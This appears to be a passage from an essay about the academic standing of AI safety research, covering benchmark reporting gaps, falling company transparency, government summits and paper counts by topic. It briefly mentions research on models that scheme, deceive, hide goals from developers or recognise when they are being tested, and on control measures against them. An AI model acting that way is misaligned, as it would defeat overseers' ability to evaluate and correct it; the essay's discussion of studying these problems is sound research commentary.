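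Perhaps the best argument for stopping is that the remaining obstacles have little to do with researchers' opinions. Academics and safety groups have, for example, published benchmarks for biased answers, dangerous knowledge and resistance to jailbreaks, which companies could run in an afternoon or two. Stanford HAI found that nearly all leading developers publish results on tests of general ability, but that most of the entries for responsible AI tests are blank. Of the models it compared, only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of them. Stanford cautions that companies do run their own safety tests, so a blank doesn't mean neglect. But outsiders can't compare the results, and publishing another benchmark would not oblige any company to report a score.

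Companies have also become more secretive while safety papers have multiplied. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on how much they disclose, including about training data, computing and effects after release. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its dangers. Academics' respect for safety research does little to change disclosure decisions made by lawyers and communications staff.

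Governments can also resist AI safety commitments for commercial and political reasons. At the 2025 summit in Paris, 64 participants signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. Stanford attributes the American refusal to a preference for innovation over regulation, while the British government said the statement put too little emphasis on national security. Neither government complained that the science was not respectable enough, though the refusals are only indirect evidence because the statement covered much more than catastrophic risk.

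### What more standing could still achieve

The conference figures include far more papers on some subjects than on others. Interpretability, alignment training, adversarial robustness and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) account for 73 percent of the safety papers since 2019. The whole LessWrong count includes 34 papers on scheming and deception, 9 on control, which tries to prevent a model from doing harm even if it tries to, and 5 on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a dangerous fault so that researchers can study it. These three subjects are among the closest to the original fear and make up about 2 percent of the total.

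The classifier put each paper under a single heading, so some research on control may be counted under monitoring or safeguards. The count also includes only accepted papers, so we can't tell whether referees rejected work on control or whether control researchers, many of whom work outside universities, never submitted any. Either way, a doctoral student who wants to study control has few conference papers to show a doubtful supervisor. AI safety as a whole was in this position around 2016, and an early, well-made paper on control could help as such papers did then.

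Researchers usually have to give up some relevance to get published, but if control is among the most relevant things they could study, such a paper would give up little. Conferences have also made this kind of work somewhat easier to publish. In 2026 NeurIPS renamed its track for datasets and benchmarks, and it now treats evaluation as a scientific subject in its own right. A researcher could, for example, submit a study of how models recognise that someone is testing them, without having to beat anyone's score.

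A respected paper can also redirect people who are already in the field. About 800 of the safety papers from 2026 had no known link to a safety organisation. If 5 percent of their authors had worked on scheming, control or model organisms instead, they would have produced about 40 papers, nearly as many as the three conferences have accepted on those subjects since 2019. In the break-even model, this raises the relevance of existing researchers' work without requiring new recruits. The LessWrong count similarly recommended improving the topics and quality of the research over simply increasing the number of people.

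*You should go to ML conferences* suggests doing this by turning forum posts about the limits of safety methods into conference papers. Its author has the impression that academic work on conceptual questions runs one to five years behind the forums and almost never cites them. The author suspects that many academics don't know the earlier work, though it may sometimes be convenient for them to present an idea as new. If a hundred newcomers who don't read the forums are about to try a method with a known flaw, a paper explaining the flaw could save them months.

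Governments are another possible audience. The countries at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit commissioned a series of reports, chaired by Bengio, on the scientific evidence about general-purpose AI. More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated someone to its advisory panel. In May 2026 Singapore convened researchers for a second time to agree on what to study next. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from the Singapore AI Safety Institute, gives more attention to autonomous agents and misuse than the previous edition did.

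Officials who have to defend a rule against a company's objections would probably rather cite a peer-reviewed paper than a blog post. Since a 1993 Supreme Court decision, federal judges in the United States may also consider peer review when they decide whether to admit an expert's evidence, though the decision said that publication isn't essential. A government that asks a hundred experts for a summary already takes AI safety seriously, but it still needs reliable results, and the failures of peer review in adversarial robustness show that acceptance at a conference doesn't guarantee them.

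Independent checking may become more important as companies pay for more of the research. OpenAI's fellows, for example, work with staff mentors and use the company's models through its public interface, without access to its internal systems. A reader who suspects that OpenAI influenced a fellow's conclusions has some reason to trust a referee with no connection to the company. This supports reviewing results on topics chosen for reasons other than publishability, a more modest aim than that of the original strategy.

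A field can also lose credibility, as neural network research did in the 1990s. Responsible AI fell from about 13 percent of the papers at AAAI's conference in 2024 to 8 percent in 2025, though a one-year change at one conference may not mean much. A bigger danger for AI safety is that its growth attracts weak papers. A referee who has read several careless papers on deceptive models may be less patient with the next one, even if it is good. Safety researchers can protect the subject's reputation by criticising bad work and by writing better papers rather than more of them.

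### Who is still unpersuaded

Many machine learning researchers accept that alignment is a real technical problem but doubt that misalignment threatens humanity. They write and review many of the papers in the table, so another safety paper will certainly reach them, but it may not give them any reason to change their minds. A paper on making chatbots 3 percent harder to jailbreak contains no argument about extinction. An experiment in which a model hides a goal from its developers and a candid paper like Ngo's both come closer, but the conferences publish few of either.

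These researchers' opinions still matter outside the field, because journalists and the public treat them as the experts. *You should go to ML conferences* makes this point, but it also claims that technical training in machine learning gives no more insight into AI risk than training in mountaineering would. That is an exaggeration, since someone who trains models at least knows how they fail.

Some of the resistance is to the people in AI safety more than to their arguments. At NeurIPS the same author met language researchers who were excited that machines were becoming intelligent but hated that this came mainly from building bigger models, with a company like OpenAI in the lead. Saphra compared academics' long-standing wariness of the safety community to suspicion of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion." A paper from a safety organisation may not do much to win over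 people who feel this way, but the same result from a university group with no ties to the community might. Such groups now write most of the safety papers.

A few prominent sceptics know the arguments well. LeCun argued against Bengio and Tegmark in a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, so a lack of respectable publications can't be why he rejects the case for existential risk. He disagrees with them about what language models can become. Results about what the models do might change his mind, but he would judge those on their merits wherever they appeared.

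Executives and ministers rarely read machine learning papers and usually hear about them from advisers who do. A chief executive may already believe that AI could be catastrophic but release a model anyway because a competitor is about to release one. To influence that decision, an adviser needs a test that the model has failed and the authority to delay the release.
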